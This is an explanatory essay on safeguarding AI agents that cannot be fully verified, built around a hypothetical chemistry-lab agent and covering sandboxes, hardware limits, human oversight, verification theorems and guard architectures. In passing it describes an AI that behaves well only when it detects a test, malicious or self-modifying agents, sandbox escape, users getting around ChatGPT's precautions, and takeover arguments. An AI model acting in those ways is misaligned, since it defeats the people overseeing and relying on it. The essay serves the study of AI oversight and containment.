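# Safeguards for AI systems that cannot be fully verified: sandboxing, physical constraints and human oversight

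## What verification, safeguards and residual risk mean

An AI safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harm whether or not the AI system behaves well. One common safeguard is the sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits which files, networks and tools a program can reach. Another is the physical constraint, a limit set by hardware or the laws of physics, such as a motor too weak to break a bone. A third is human oversight, in which people monitor the system and have the authority, information and time to stop or correct it. Engineers have long put similar measures around presses and reactors. They matter for AI because nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose AI system will behave safely on every input it may receive, and there are mathematical reasons to doubt that anybody will. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithmic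 filter can block all the programs that behave in some dangerous way and let every other program through.

People are already giving real work to AI agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, for example by running code or operating equipment. One proposal is therefore to rely on safeguards that don't require proving anything about the AI.

### An agent in a chemistry laboratory

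An AI agent is in charge of a hypothetical chemistry laboratory. A chemist sets a goal, such as a better yield from a reaction. The agent writes and runs code to plan experiments and analyse results, moves a robot arm that carries vials and pours liquids, and orders reagents when stocks run low.

Parts of this laboratory already exist. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) lists several systems that have run physical experiments, starting in 2023 with Coscientist, in which a language model planned the work, chose the tools and controlled the laboratory's automation. Autonomy varies a good deal between systems. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) notes that people can still prepare the samples in a laboratory that has an agent, so the imagined laboratory is more autonomous than many real ones.

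Mistakes are more serious when software controls laboratory equipment. A false sentence from a chatbot is a nuisance, but a wrong command to a laboratory can wreck equipment or create a hazard, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes.

### Verification and testing

Verification and testing both check a system against a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "The flask never gets hotter than 80 °C" is a specification. "Never make anything dangerous" is too vague to be one until someone defines "dangerous" in terms a computer can check. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses and runs the experiments, writes specifications as a list of functions of the laboratory's state *x*, each of which must stay at or below zero: *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0. For the flask, *c* is the temperature minus 80.

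Verification means showing, by proof or complete checking, that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. This is ordinary engineering for small programs. Suppose the heater's control program takes the target temperature *s* that the agent requests and passes on min(*s*, 80), the smaller of *s* and 80. Since min(*s*, 80) ≤ 80 for every number *s*, this proves that the heater never receives a target above 80, whether the agent is competent, confused or malicious.

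But the proof covers only the target, and the specification is about the flask. Connecting them requires a description of how the heater, the thermometer and the liquid behave. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call such a description a world model. Their safety guarantee needs a specification, a world model and a verifier, which produces the proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model. If the thermometer slips out of the flask, it measures the air instead, and the heater keeps heating even though the proof is still correct. If the mixture decomposes violently at 60 °C, the laboratory can catch fire even if the specification is met.

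Testing covers only some cases. If an agent completes 1,000 trial experiments without a failure, the result still allows a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, because a system with that rate would pass all 1,000 trials about 5% of the time. Even that bound assumes that future experiments will resemble the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without trouble, after which human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The car's earlier record is then weak evidence of how safely it will drive in the new traffic. They also suggest that a system might detect features peculiar to the test and behave well only there.

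Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, finds more of them than random trials would, but it still misses some. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated over several months, yet according to Dalrymple and colleagues, users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

Testing and verification can each find faults that the other cannot, so testing is more than an inferior substitute for verification. A test in the laboratory uses the real thermometer, including its loose fitting, while a proof uses someone's description of it.

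### What three safeguards stop, and what they let through

A safeguard leaves open what the agent will do and limits what can come of it. Take one of each kind.

The laboratory runs the agent's code in a sandbox. One day the agent writes a clean-up script with a wrong folder name that would delete a year of results from the university's file server. The script fails because the sandbox has no route to that server. Another day the agent writes a script that tells a pump to add a reagent faster than the cooling system can remove the heat. The sandbox lets this command through because the agent has to control the pump to run the laboratory. More generally, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that sandboxing works by keeping an agent from acting directly on the world, so it doesn't help when the agent's job is to do so. Commands like the one to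 the pump are valid as code but dangerous as chemistry. *Safe-SDL* calls this mismatch the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" and treats it as the central problem of such laboratories.

The arm has a limit on how hard it can push. If the agent swings the arm into a technician's hand, the limit means she gets a bump instead of losing her fingers. It does not stop the arm from pouring acid into a waste bottle that contains bleach, which releases chlorine gas, because pouring takes hardly any force. *Open questions in physical AI safety* distinguishes action safety (no collisions, no excessive force) from decision safety (whether the action was the right one in context), and argues that robotics handles the first well but has almost nothing to guard the second. Better force sensors would not close this gap. *PREVENT* (2025) notes that force and torque sensors on mobile laboratory robots do not reveal a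 spill or a contaminated glove in the robot's path.

Finally, a chemist must approve every reagent order before it goes out. She rejects an order for 50 litres of a flammable solvent when the experiment needs half a litre. But she approves an oxidiser in March and an organic solvent in April because each order form looks routine, and the two end up on the same shelf, where a leak could start a fire. She could have caught the problem by checking the full inventory each time, but perhaps she did so only in the first week. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too much, and *Safe-SDL* warns that operators who must watch too much information become less vigilant.

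### Defence in depth

The laboratory's three safeguards don't prevent the arm from pouring acid into bleach. The command is permitted, the arm stays within its force limit, and the chemist reviews orders but not individual pours. Because each safeguard addresses a different harm, each of those harms has only one layer of protection, and some other harms, including this one, have none.

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. For the waste bottle, the laboratory could have the chemist approve experiment plans as well as orders, and add a program that checks each planned pour against a table of chemicals that must not be mixed. Gas would then appear only if both the chemist and the program missed the mistake. *Safe-SDL* proposes similar layers throughout. A language model drafts the plan, a separate safety program simulates it and checks it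 against the specification, and low-level controllers block any command that would break a local limit. It also concentrates formal proof on a few components that, unlike the language model, are small enough to verify, such as the safety program's decision rules and the emergency shutdown.

Layering safeguards can make failure much rarer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in *n* occasions, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² occasions. Two independent checks that each miss one dangerous pour in 100 would together miss one in 10,000.

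The figure of one in 10,000 holds only if the two checks are independent. If the chemist and the checking program both rely on the label on the waste bottle, and the agent printed that label, one wrong label defeats both checks. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### Why residual risk is never zero

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the international guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it are in place. For an AI system, this is the risk left after people have designed, trained and tested the system, verified it where they can, and added safeguards.

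Suppose, for illustration, that the agent plans a dangerous mixture once in 1,000 experiments, the chemist who reviews the plans misses one such mixture in 20, and the laboratory runs 2,000 experiments a year. The laboratory can then expect two dangerous plans a year and an accident about once every ten years. If ten laboratories adopt the same set-up, they can expect about one accident a year between them, although the risk at each laboratory is unchanged.

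The laboratory can lower its residual risk but cannot bring it to zero. The ISO/IEC guide ranks the ways of reducing risk and puts inherently safe design first, because it removes the hazard instead of guarding it. A laboratory that stops using bleach, for example, will not have that accident with the waste bottle. Guards and protective devices come second, because even well-designed ones have failed or been bypassed in practice. Information for users comes third, because people may not follow it. But a laboratory cannot remove every hazard, since it could do very little chemistry without reactive chemicals. The guide states that all products and systems include hazards, and therefore some residual risk.

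The calculation above also omits every hazard that nobody thought of. IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk*, a drilling-industry glossary entry, quotes an ISO definition with the note that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". Unidentified risk is hard to measure, and it is probably the larger worry with a technology as new as AI agents. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, use the same vocabulary for general-purpose AI and also acknowledge that some risks may remain unidentified. Safety engineering assumes that people make mistakes, so none of its steps, including listing the hazards, can provide absolute certainty.

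Residual risk also depends on the stage at which it is measured. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, separates the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user has added their own. The company that trained the agent is in the designer's position, and the laboratory is in the user's. The company may have good reason to accept an agent that occasionally proposes a bad mixture in a chat window, but the laboratory has connected the same agent to a pump that could dispense it.

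If risk cannot be reduced to zero, "safe" has to allow for some risk. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because a buyer might take the word "safety" as a guarantee.

### Three views

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what to build. One view is to limit what the system can do. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, wants hardware to bound a machine's speed, force and reach regardless of its software. A second view is to prove what can be proved. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, hold that even the most intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible, and that where no proof exists,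 a malicious one will very likely find the gap. A third view is not to rely on barriers against a system more capable than the barriers' builders. *Thinking inside the box* found considerable difficulties in controlling even an AI that only answers questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue in their book that anyone who builds superhuman AI loses control of it by default. The first two views can be combined by trying to prove that a barrier is correct, which *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes to do for the software between an agent and the outside world.

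Much of the disagreement is about facts. Will a sandbox hold when the program inside it is better at finding flaws than the people who built it? Can a physical limit be tight enough to prevent serious harm and still leave the machine useful? Do human overseers catch the errors that get past everything else, or do they mostly approve without checking? Can anyone write a specification that captures the harms people care about, and does a proof about a model of the world hold in the real world? When one safeguard fails, how often do the others fail with it? The rest of the disagreement is about judgement, namely how much residual risk is tolerable and who has the right to accept it for the people who would bear it.

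## Why a general AI system cannot be exhaustively verified

One line of algebra was enough to check the laboratory's heater program in every case. The agent that sends it temperatures is much harder to check because it accepts any text, writes and runs its own code, and gets its behaviour from training rather than line-by-line design. A complete check faces four obstacles, which come from computability, complexity, statistics and the difficulty of writing specifications. Each rules out something different, although people often cite them together as proof that AI cannot be verified. Some of the published results also prove less than their summaries suggest.

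### No program can check every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is "never sends the command to pour acid into bleach". The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as "has fewer than 1,000 lines", which can be checked by counting.

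The proof shows that a checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever sends the acid-and-bleach command. For any program *M* and input *w*, we can write a new program that silently simulates *M* on *w* and sends the command if *M* stops. The new program sends the command exactly when *M* halts on *w*, so checking it would reveal whether *M* halts. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the general version, in which the new program, instead of sending the command, behaves like any program that has the property being checked. Other researchers have used the same reduction to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI can be contained.

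The argument assumes that the checker must handle any *M*. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, therefore call "arbitrary" the key word. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as a proof that min(*s*, 80) never exceeds 80. In an annual contest, tools try to prove or refute properties of particular C and Java programs, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth. The theorem is also compatible with a tool that answers "unknown" when it can't decide.

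It is also unclear whether the theorem applies to real machines. A closed computer with *b* bits of memory has at most 2^*b* states, so if it runs for longer than 2^*b* steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. This solves the halting problem for that computer in principle, but it is useless in practice because one megabit of memory already allows 2^1,000,000 states, as Melo and colleagues point out. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, likewise grants that deployed language models, strictly speaking, fall outside Rice's theorem because they take in a limited amount of text and compute with limited precision. An agent is closer to what the theorem describes, since it calls the model in a loop and can write its own programs. For the model itself, the main obstacle to exhaustive verification is the time it would take.

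### Checks that would take too long

A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all in practice, although doing so is possible in principle because the model does a fixed amount of computation to produce each word-piece. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 pieces each.

A cleverer check uses the network's structure. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *z* and outputs max(0, *z*). A unit is therefore either off or passing *z* along unchanged. Once someone fixes which units are off, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. But *n* units can have up to 2^*n* such combinations. As Agarwal recounts, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Anyone who finds a violation can demonstrate it quickly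 by running the network on that input. But a method that always found a violation quickly, or showed that there was none, would also quickly solve every other problem in the class NP, which complexity theorists generally assume is impossible (P ≠ NP).

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't determine how well verification tools do on the networks people build. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition measures this every year. In a typical task, a tool receives a network that reads handwritten digits, one picture, and a small limit on how much each pixel may change. The tool has to prove that no change within that limit alters the network's answer, or find one that does. If the picture has 784 pixels and each may move up or down by up to two grey levels, the proof covers about 10^548 pictures, far too many to test individually.

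The same tool, α,β-CROWN, came first in both 2025 and 2026. It computes bounds on what the network can output over a whole set of inputs, and if the bounds are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the process. The benchmarks in both years included networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with 300 ReLU units each, and the image classifier VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, more than 1,000 times as many. The tools don't necessarily solve every task on a benchmark network, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. One of the 2025 tools had a method that works better on larger networks, but its guarantees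 are only probabilistic, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

These networks differ from a laboratory agent in size, but the more important difference is probably that an agent lacks a clear property to prove. A robustness proof shows that a network's answer doesn't change in the neighbourhood of one picture, which is an obvious property to want. Nobody has an equally precise property for every message an agent might receive. Even the proofs about pictures are somewhat idealised, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the real network rounds its numbers. To judge borderline violations, Ladner and colleagues had to fix the software version and set a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on outputs, and they accept that the verdict in such cases can depend on how the numbers are rounded.

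*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) extends the complexity argument to rules written in words. The rules contain *n* ambiguous terms with two meanings each, and constraints exclude some combinations of meanings. In Young's example, "helpful" means either doing what users request or serving their best interests, "honest" means either avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. Doing what users request requires a record of the conversation, which rules out the "not recording" reading of "privacy", and correcting misconceptions requires the "best interests" reading of "helpful". Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints. Young's problem is to decide whether a statement is correct in claiming that its own terms have at least one consistent reading.

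Young proves that this problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a set of three-part clauses. Each variable becomes a term, each truth value a meaning and each clause a constraint. The translation is valid, but so direct that the new problem is more or less 3-SAT with different labels. The proof also concerns whether rules are consistent, not whether an AI has understood them.

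NP-hardness doesn't support Young's further conclusion that an AI which responds to complex rules within ordinary waiting times cannot have checked its reading completely. It describes how the worst-case time grows as the rules get longer, and doesn't set a minimum time for any particular rulebook. For example, twenty ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each give about a million readings, which a computer can go through in a moment.

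### How much testing a rare failure takes

If a proof is out of reach, one can test and accept a small chance of being wrong. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, and it is why 1,000 experiments without a failure were still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000.

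To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion trials, a tester needs about three billion trials without a failure. A laboratory running one trial an hour would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand such laboratories would need about 340 years. A single failure in those three billion trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a billion.

Aviation has used a target of one in a billion for decades. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so engineers who ran one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

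The two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, also looked for ways to shorten the testing. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement, but for one program they estimated that the last bug that needed removing would take about 340,000 years to appear. Another was to run several separately written versions and take the majority result, but this requires showing that the versions fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they are independent, two of them should fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, it would take more than 1,000 years of testing to have a reasonable chance of noticing the difference. Butler and Finelli show that testing cannot establish that software is this reliable, not that such software cannot exist. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508,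 an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Language models partly fit this description, since a developer can run many copies at once. At 1,000 prompts a second, three billion prompts take 35 days. But somebody then has to judge three billion answers, and an automatic judge will miss the kinds of failure it cannot recognise. The prompts also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when some users deliberately look for prompts that the developer has not tested.

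Testing works well enough for more modest targets. A laboratory that can tolerate one dangerous command in 100,000 needs 300,000 trials without a dangerous command, which a simulator might run in a week.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal combines the limits on proof and on testing into a trilemma, and claims that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at the same time when the inputs are open-ended. A sound verifier never passes an unsafe system, a complete verifier never rejects a safe one, and a tractable verifier has a running time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the system.

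Agarwal's example is a classifier with one parameter, θ, that takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs. A classifier with θ = 0.04, which is aligned, and one with θ = 0.06, which isn't, differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 sees identical results from both. To remain sound, the tester must reject both, and because one of them is aligned, the tester is not complete. Any *n* tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide.

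But a tester who knows the standard would try *x* = 0.05. An output of 1 means θ is below 0.05, and an output of 0 means it is at least 0.05, so this single test settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. A verifier that can read θ settles that case too. Agarwal's general bound avoids this objection by placing the boundary between safe and unsafe after the tester has chosen the tests. The example therefore fairly represents testing from the outside by someone who doesn't know where the boundary lies. It has little bearing on tools such as α,β-CROWN, which read the network's parameters and cover infinitely many inputs without trying them one at a time.

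The trilemma still holds because it follows from NP-completeness alone. A sound, complete and tractable verifier for ReLU networks would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Developers must therefore choose which property to give up. Exact solvers are slow in the worst case. Fast bounding methods are incomplete, so they return "inconclusive" for some safe networks. Red-teaming, benchmarks and the other usual evaluations of language models are unsound, so an unsafe model can pass.

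Agarwal also ran a small experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, whose output was supposed to stay at or above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. A fast bounding method certified this for sub-squares of up to 49% of the area. It was inconclusive from 64% upwards, and for the full square it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. This is weak evidence for the trilemma. The network got 95% of a grid of points right, so it may violate the property somewhere in the square, in which case "inconclusive" was the best possible answer from a method that never looks for violations. An exact check would also have been easy. With two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces, far fewer than the four billion on-off combinations that 32 units could have in the worst case.

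### Writing down what harm means

Even a perfect verifier needs a specification to check against. Young argues from information theory that no specification can fully capture a concept such as harm. Let *O* be the truth about whether something is harmful, and *S* the specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain *O* is, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *S*) is the part of this uncertainty that the specification removes. Young's result is that, for an ambiguous concept outside the system,

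*I*(*O*; *S*) < *H*(*O*).

By definition, however, *I*(*O*; *S*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *S*), where the last term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the specification. The inequality is therefore equivalent to *H*(*O* | *S*) > 0, meaning that the specification leaves some cases unsettled. Ambiguity alone doesn't guarantee this. If *O* is a coin toss and *S* is a record of how it landed, the two sides are equal. The data-processing inequality, which Young invokes, gives only "less than or equal to". The strict version comes from the premise that harm lies outside anything a specification can define, which was the point in dispute.

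The premise may well be true. Young notes that medicine has not fully defined harm after millennia of trying. But the inequality holds whether a rulebook settles 999,999 cases in a million or none, so it doesn't show how large the gap is.

A specification can be safe without matching the concept of harm exactly, because it can forbid everything harmful along with much that is harmless. For example, a rule that a robot arm must never move prevents every dangerous movement without identifying which movements are dangerous. But when the concept is vague, designers must either forbid a good deal of useful work or leave some harms out of the specification.

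*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a more informative theorem about agents that maximise a reward function written by people. For the result to be safe, this function must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward function. The minimum depends partly on which outcomes the agent can bring about, and the paper argues that it can be prohibitively large. The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the true values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that knowing how bad one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Human values have more structure than that. For example, anyone who knows that burning one technician is bad can infer that burning another is also bad.

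Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a formal definition of harm, in which an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. This is precise enough for a computer to check, but someone has to supply the default. Suppose the agent notices a gas leak that it didn't cause and says nothing. Its silence does no harm if the default is a laboratory with no agent, since nobody is worse off, but it is harmful if the default is a laboratory with a competent colleague in it.

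### Systems that change themselves

A proof about an AI system may no longer apply after the system rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns its next version, and asks which programs keep their safety status, meaning that both versions are safe or both are unsafe. For a broad class of rules, no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, this time applied to the property "keeps its safety status" instead of "is safe".

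Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even when someone knows that the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In that example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the update rule always produces a program that answers at most one. Every new version is unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem holds in this example only because it can be impossible to tell whether the *current* version is safe, but the conclusion is about cases where that is already known.

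The weaker claim that some kinds of self-modification are unpredictable is true. Suppose "safe" means answering question A correctly, and the next version will do so only if the current version would eventually finish working on question B. Predicting whether the update is safe then requires solving the halting problem, no matter how thoroughly anyone has checked the current answer to A. Other kinds of self-modification are harmless, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system that can make only a small, fixed set of changes. An agent that adjusts the stirring speed between two limits is very different from one that rewrites its own planning software. The laboratory could stop the second agent after each change and check the new version before it runs, but this would cause delays, and the laboratory would still face all the difficulties of checking that version.

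### Systems designed to be checked

In response to Rice's theorem, Melo and colleagues propose that designers start with a finite set of components proved to be aligned and combine them only through operations that preserve alignment. Any system built this way is also aligned, so nobody has to analyse it from scratch. The proposal also requires every system to halt within a fixed number of steps, so that there is always an output to judge. A separate judge program can then check each output and replace any that fail with a harmless one.

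The proposal acknowledges most of its limits. Halting makes a complete check possible but doesn't make it fast. An agent that calls a halting model in a loop may itself run forever, so the loop needs its own step counter. A system that always halts can still be misaligned. The filter depends entirely on the judge, which brings back the problem of specification. A judge that checks one order at a time would repeat the chemist's mistake with the oxidiser and the solvent, because orders that are each acceptable can form a series that isn't.

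Gumbau Mezquita objects that the proposal shifts the difficulty without removing it. An algorithm can check any one finite system, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement holds in every finite system. A system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. A laboratory, however, needs a guarantee about the system it is running. If that system could turn into anything, the sensible response is to restrict the changes it can make, as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges.

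Aerospace engineers reached a similar position about ordinary computers long ago. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only for systems designed to allow it. The heater's limiter easily meets that condition, and so could a program that checks each planned pour against a table of incompatible chemicals. This is one reason some researchers would rather verify the barrier around an AI than the AI itself. A large language model is a poor candidate for verification because training set its billions of parameters without regard to whether anything could be proved about them. The worst-case theorems rule out a universal verifier that always returns the right verdict on any AI system, but they leave open the possibility of verifying a future general system designed for that purpose.

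## The case for limiting what an AI system can do

If nobody can check what an AI system will do in every case, one response is to restrict what it is able to do. Young contrasts software safety, which is meant to define what an AI "should" do, with a foundation of "can't", meaning hardware limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software is doing. Young compares these limits to a circuit breaker, which responds only to the current, so no argument or deception by the software can change when it trips.

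### The argument step by step

The laboratory's reagent pump is a good test of this idea, since the sandbox could not stop the agent from telling the pump to add a reagent faster than the cooling system could remove the heat. The argument for a physical limit goes as follows:

1. Nobody can predict every command that the agent will send to the pump.
2. The agent can cause this accident only through the pump.
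3. Suppose each millilitre of reagent releases 200 joules when it reacts, and the cooling system removes 200 joules a second. The mixture then overheats only if the pump delivers more than one millilitre a second, and the laboratory fits a pump with a top speed of half that.
4. No command can now cause the accident, whether the agent is confused, hacked or malicious.

In general, whichever action the agent picks, the harm is at most that of the most harmful action the hardware allows. Working out this limit takes knowledge of pumps and chemistry, but not of how the agent makes its choices. This is an advantage because engineers understand pumps much better than they understand language models.

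The designers can still get the chemistry wrong. If the flask is too cold for the reaction to start, the reagent collects in it and may later react all at once, even if the pump delivered it slowly. A small reservoir would limit the heat released. Fifty millilitres of reagent can release 10,000 joules, which would warm half a litre of watery mixture by only about 5 °C. But the robot arm must also be unable to refill the reservoir, or *A* is larger than the designers thought.

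The argument only requires that the agent's behaviour be hard to predict, which few people dispute, so it doesn't depend on Young's theorems about verification and specification. Young presents the hardware limits as a complement to software safety, and the work is still at the conceptual stage. One long-term plan is to work with robotics laboratories to identify which safety limits hardware can enforce on existing robots and which depend on software. Young also asks whether restricting an agent's actions could make verification tractable.

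### Why safety engineers rank barriers above people

Workplace safety has long followed a similar principle. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, ranks five kinds of measure by their general effectiveness. The laboratory could use all five:

| Level | What it does | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Elimination | Removes the hazard | Stop using bleach |
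| 2. Substitution | Replaces the hazard with something safer | Use a less flammable solvent |
| 3. Engineering controls | Keep the hazard away from people | Fit a slow pump and a small reservoir |
| 4. Administrative controls | Change how people work | Have a chemist approve each order |
| 5. Personal protective equipment | Protects the person exposed | Wear goggles and gloves |

The top three levels rank higher because they work without much human effort. Approving orders protects the laboratory only if the chemist does it carefully every time, whereas the pump stays slow however careful the chemist is. *Safe-SDL* adds that traditional laboratory safety assumes people are present to use their judgement and step in. If the agent runs experiments overnight, there may be nobody there to do so.

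According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls are part of the original design, don't get in the way of the work, and prevent users from modifying them. In this laboratory the agent is one of the users, so the limit on the pump should be in the motor, not in a settings file that the agent can edit. A sandbox also works without anyone's attention, which makes it most like an engineering control, but it is software and people can change its settings. The ranking is a generalisation, and a careful chemist may well do better than a badly designed barrier.

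The European Union's Machinery Regulation legally requires manufacturers to follow the ISO/IEC guide's order of priority: safe design, then protective measures, then user information. If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, its control system must keep it within its "defined task and movement space". Autonomous mobile machines must carry out their safety functions themselves, even when a remote supervisor is giving them orders. The regulation therefore treats supervision as an addition to built-in limits. It also calls for designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and watching an AI agent run experiments all day is monitoring of this kind.

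### The trouble with "guardrails"

AI developers often call their safeguards guardrails. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a longer paper on the subject, asks whether thinking of risk control as guardrails is too simple. It draws on safety engineering for more specific and detailed strategies, especially for general-purpose AI.

The guardrail metaphor hides some important differences. A road guardrail is a barrier at a known danger spot, and engineers design it for vehicles up to a certain weight and speed. In AI, people use the word for training a model to refuse requests, for a filter on its answers, and sometimes for a human reviewer. Training a model to refuse is more like teaching a driver to steer well than putting up a barrier. A laboratory that buys an agent "with guardrails" still has to find out which hazards they address and what would get past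 them.

### Trusting a simple guard instead of the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the engineering case by contrasting two approaches to systems that contain AI. In the "trustworthiness" approach, engineers try to make the AI itself reliable through training, testing and internal guardrails. In the "dependability" approach, on which the paper concentrates, they trust the AI as little as possible and rely on simpler components that guard it. Engineers can understand a simple guard almost completely, which they cannot yet do for a large neural network.

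Guarding is also easier than verification. A verifier has to show that the AI behaves safely in every situation it might meet, while a guard only has to check the situations that arise. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An AI flies the drone, a conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone strays. The safety argument therefore doesn't depend on how well the AI flies.

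Nuclear plants have several such layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions drift towards the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if they go beyond it. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety target. The limitation system is still useful because it reduces the frequency of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

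Some laboratories already separate the agent from the equipment in this way. In *PUDA* (2026), an agent can choose from a list of named commands and set their parameters, but only human-reviewed code can move the hardware, and the agent cannot rewrite that code during an experiment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that simulates each plan before running it and checks it against limits on container volumes, stirring speeds and chemical combinations.

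*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) puts a filter between an agent and a physics experiment on trapped ions. The filter enforces limits such as a cap on radio-frequency power, but doesn't check whether an experiment is sensible. Its designers assume that the agent may make mistakes or read misleading text, but is not itself malicious.

A guard can be simple only if the things it checks are easy to measure. A drone's position is easy to measure, but a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path.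 A guard that relied on the same software would have had the same problem.

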